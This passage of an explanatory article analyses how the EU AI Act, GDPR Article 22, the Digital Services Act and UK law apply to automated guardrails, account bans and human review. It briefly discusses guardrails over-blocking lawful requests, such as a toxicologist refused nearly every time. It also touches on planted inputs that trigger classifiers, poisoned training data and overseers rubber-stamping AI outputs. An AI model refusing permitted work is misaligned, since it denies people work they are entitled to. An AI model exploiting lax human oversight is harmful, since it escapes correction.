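The word "separately" should at least stop the second reviewer from copying the first. But the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Under the preamble, an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. The log would show that two people confirmed the match but not what they looked at. The second confirmation would be worth more if that reviewer had other evidence, such as the name on the fan's ticket, but Article 14(5) doesn't require any.

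Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match also means some correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, independently of the other, the stadium will fail to act on 19% of them. That may be acceptable when the stadium is looking for banned fans, but less so when it is searching for a missing child.

### Redundancy as an option

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a possible means. A developer could therefore comply with a single, sufficiently robust detector, which the single-failure criterion for reactors would not allow. Article 15 also calls for measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which would include planted text that triggers a classifier.

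Article 15 contains no failure rates. Those could come from harmonised standards, technical documents that developers can follow to be legally presumed compliant. A standard for Article 15 could set a minimum fault tolerance for each level of risk, as IEC 61508 does for industrial equipment. But according to the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), preparation of the standards is delayed. Until they are ready, developers have to judge how much redundancy is enough.

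Most guardrails fall outside Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not general chatbots or content moderation. A filter inside a hiring tool would have to comply as part of that tool.

Another part of the amending law gives companies a reason to add guardrails. It bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, starting on December 2, 2026, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "runtime prompt guardrails" and content classification among the possible safeguards, which must demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such images. Like the reactor criterion, their explanation addresses missed trips but leaves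 false trips to the operator, setting no limit on how many lawful requests the guardrails may block.

### When software may decide about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any software, so it covers many more guardrails. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

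A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to a practice much like an account ban and fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low.

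CNIL, the French authority that received the complaints, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Article 22 applied because no person took part in the decisions and a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber.

Uber has appealed. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the courts uphold the decision, companies will have to treat even a temporary suspension as significant under Article 22 when it stops someone's income.

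### A moderator who confirms every flag

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee give the final approval. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan because of her score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline and argued that its customers made the decisions.

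The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also pointed out that SCHUFA's argument would have left nobody both required and able to explain the score, since the agency had supposedly decided nothing and the bank hadn't calculated it.

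Suppose a platform buys risk scores from an outside company, and a moderator closes every account that scores above 0.95. By the same reasoning, the outside company may already have made the decision when it produced the score. It would need one of the three justifications itself and would owe the banned user an explanation. In a later case (C-203/22, February 2025), the court held that such an explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. As Rijo explains, a company that claims a trade secret must put the claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer. A banned user could learn more about the signals behind a ban from such an explanation than from any public database.

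If the platform runs the classifier itself, there is no third party, and the question is whether the moderator's part counts as human involvement. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires that involvement to be meaningful rather than token. A moderator who confirms whatever the classifier flags therefore doesn't take the ban outside Article 22.

Neither the court nor the guidance sets an approval rate that separates a real review from a token one, and a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence would be whether moderators see anything besides the score, have enough time to examine it, and can reverse the decision without a manager's permission.

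### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would instead state when companies may make them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

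The EU's governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council's later draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated May 21, keeps the wording about a right, but its preamble still allows a company to automate a decision that a person could also have taken.

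This matters for bans because a company that closes tens of thousands of accounts a day can show much more easily that automation is useful than that no person could do the work. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, after which the two will negotiate. The present Article 22 applies until they finish.

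The UK loosened its version on February 5, 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced its Article 22. British companies no longer need one of the three justifications for a significant automated decision, unless it uses especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. The UK articles apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", so adding a moderator who approves everything doesn't exempt a company from them either.

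An EU company has to justify automating a decision before it acts, while a UK company mainly has to offer a remedy afterwards. Someone whose account is wrongly banned may notice little difference, because an EU company that relies on its contract with the user to justify the automation has to offer much the same remedies.

### Who decides an appeal

The Digital Services Act covers even the removal of one post, whether or not the effect on the user is significant. A service that stores users' content must give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the service's rules. It must also disclose any automated means it used to find the content or make the decision. Platforms' reasons go into the public database, which lists 43% of recent decisions as fully automated. Services must also describe their automated tools in their terms and, unless they are small,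 publish indicators of the tools' accuracy.

The first decision may be entirely automatic. Article 20 then requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to give users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them. If software alone rejected Camille Hanson's appeal to Meta, treating a user in the EU the same way would break this rule.

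Article 20 doesn't require the staff to look at anything new, such as the login records that might have cleared Athenia Rodney.

### Should the law require a person?

The argument for requiring a person is partly about responsibility. Monique Verdier of the Dutch authority said, in a statement that Sterling quotes, that a computer should not take decisions with such consequences on its own. She said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." A person can also ask why a driver took a detour and find out that the road was closed, which software that measures only the route can't detect.

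The argument against human oversight is that people supervise machines badly. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox": people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures, which makes better systems harder to supervise. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study fit this account. The post goes too far in claiming that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge the problem, since the Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not make them more careful. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that oversight depends on the person's training and authority, and isn't meant to solve every problem.

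Waiting for a person can also do harm. A hacked account may go on sending fraudulent messages until somebody reaches it in the queue.

Human approval in advance makes sense when decisions are few and hard to reverse, such as ending a driver's livelihood. For mass bans, human review is probably more useful on appeal, because the user can then supply facts that the classifier didn't have. Reviewing appeals also takes far less work than approving every ban, since Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. However, it doesn't help users who never appeal.

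### Which guardrail actions the rules reach

No court has yet applied these laws to most of the guardrails around language models. The table shows the most plausible reading.

| Action | GDPR Article 22 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request | Rarely, because the effect is small | Probably not, because the service removes nothing the user stored |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Rarely | Probably not |
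| Temporary suspension | Yes, if it cuts off income or has a similar effect | Reasons, plus an appeal on public platforms |
| Permanent ban | Often, especially if it ends a paid contract | Reasons, plus an appeal on public platforms |

A toxicologist whose requests are nearly all refused could argue that the refusals together affect them significantly, though no single refusal would.

The right to an appeal under the Digital Services Act may not cover chatbots. It applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and most conversations with a chatbot are private. A banned chatbot user may therefore have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR to get a person to review the ban.

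Article 22 protects people, not companies. If OpenAI cuts off a whole business because one of its customers set off a classifier, the business can't invoke the article. The business's other customers would have to show that OpenAI had made a decision about them, even though the classifier had never flagged anything they wrote.
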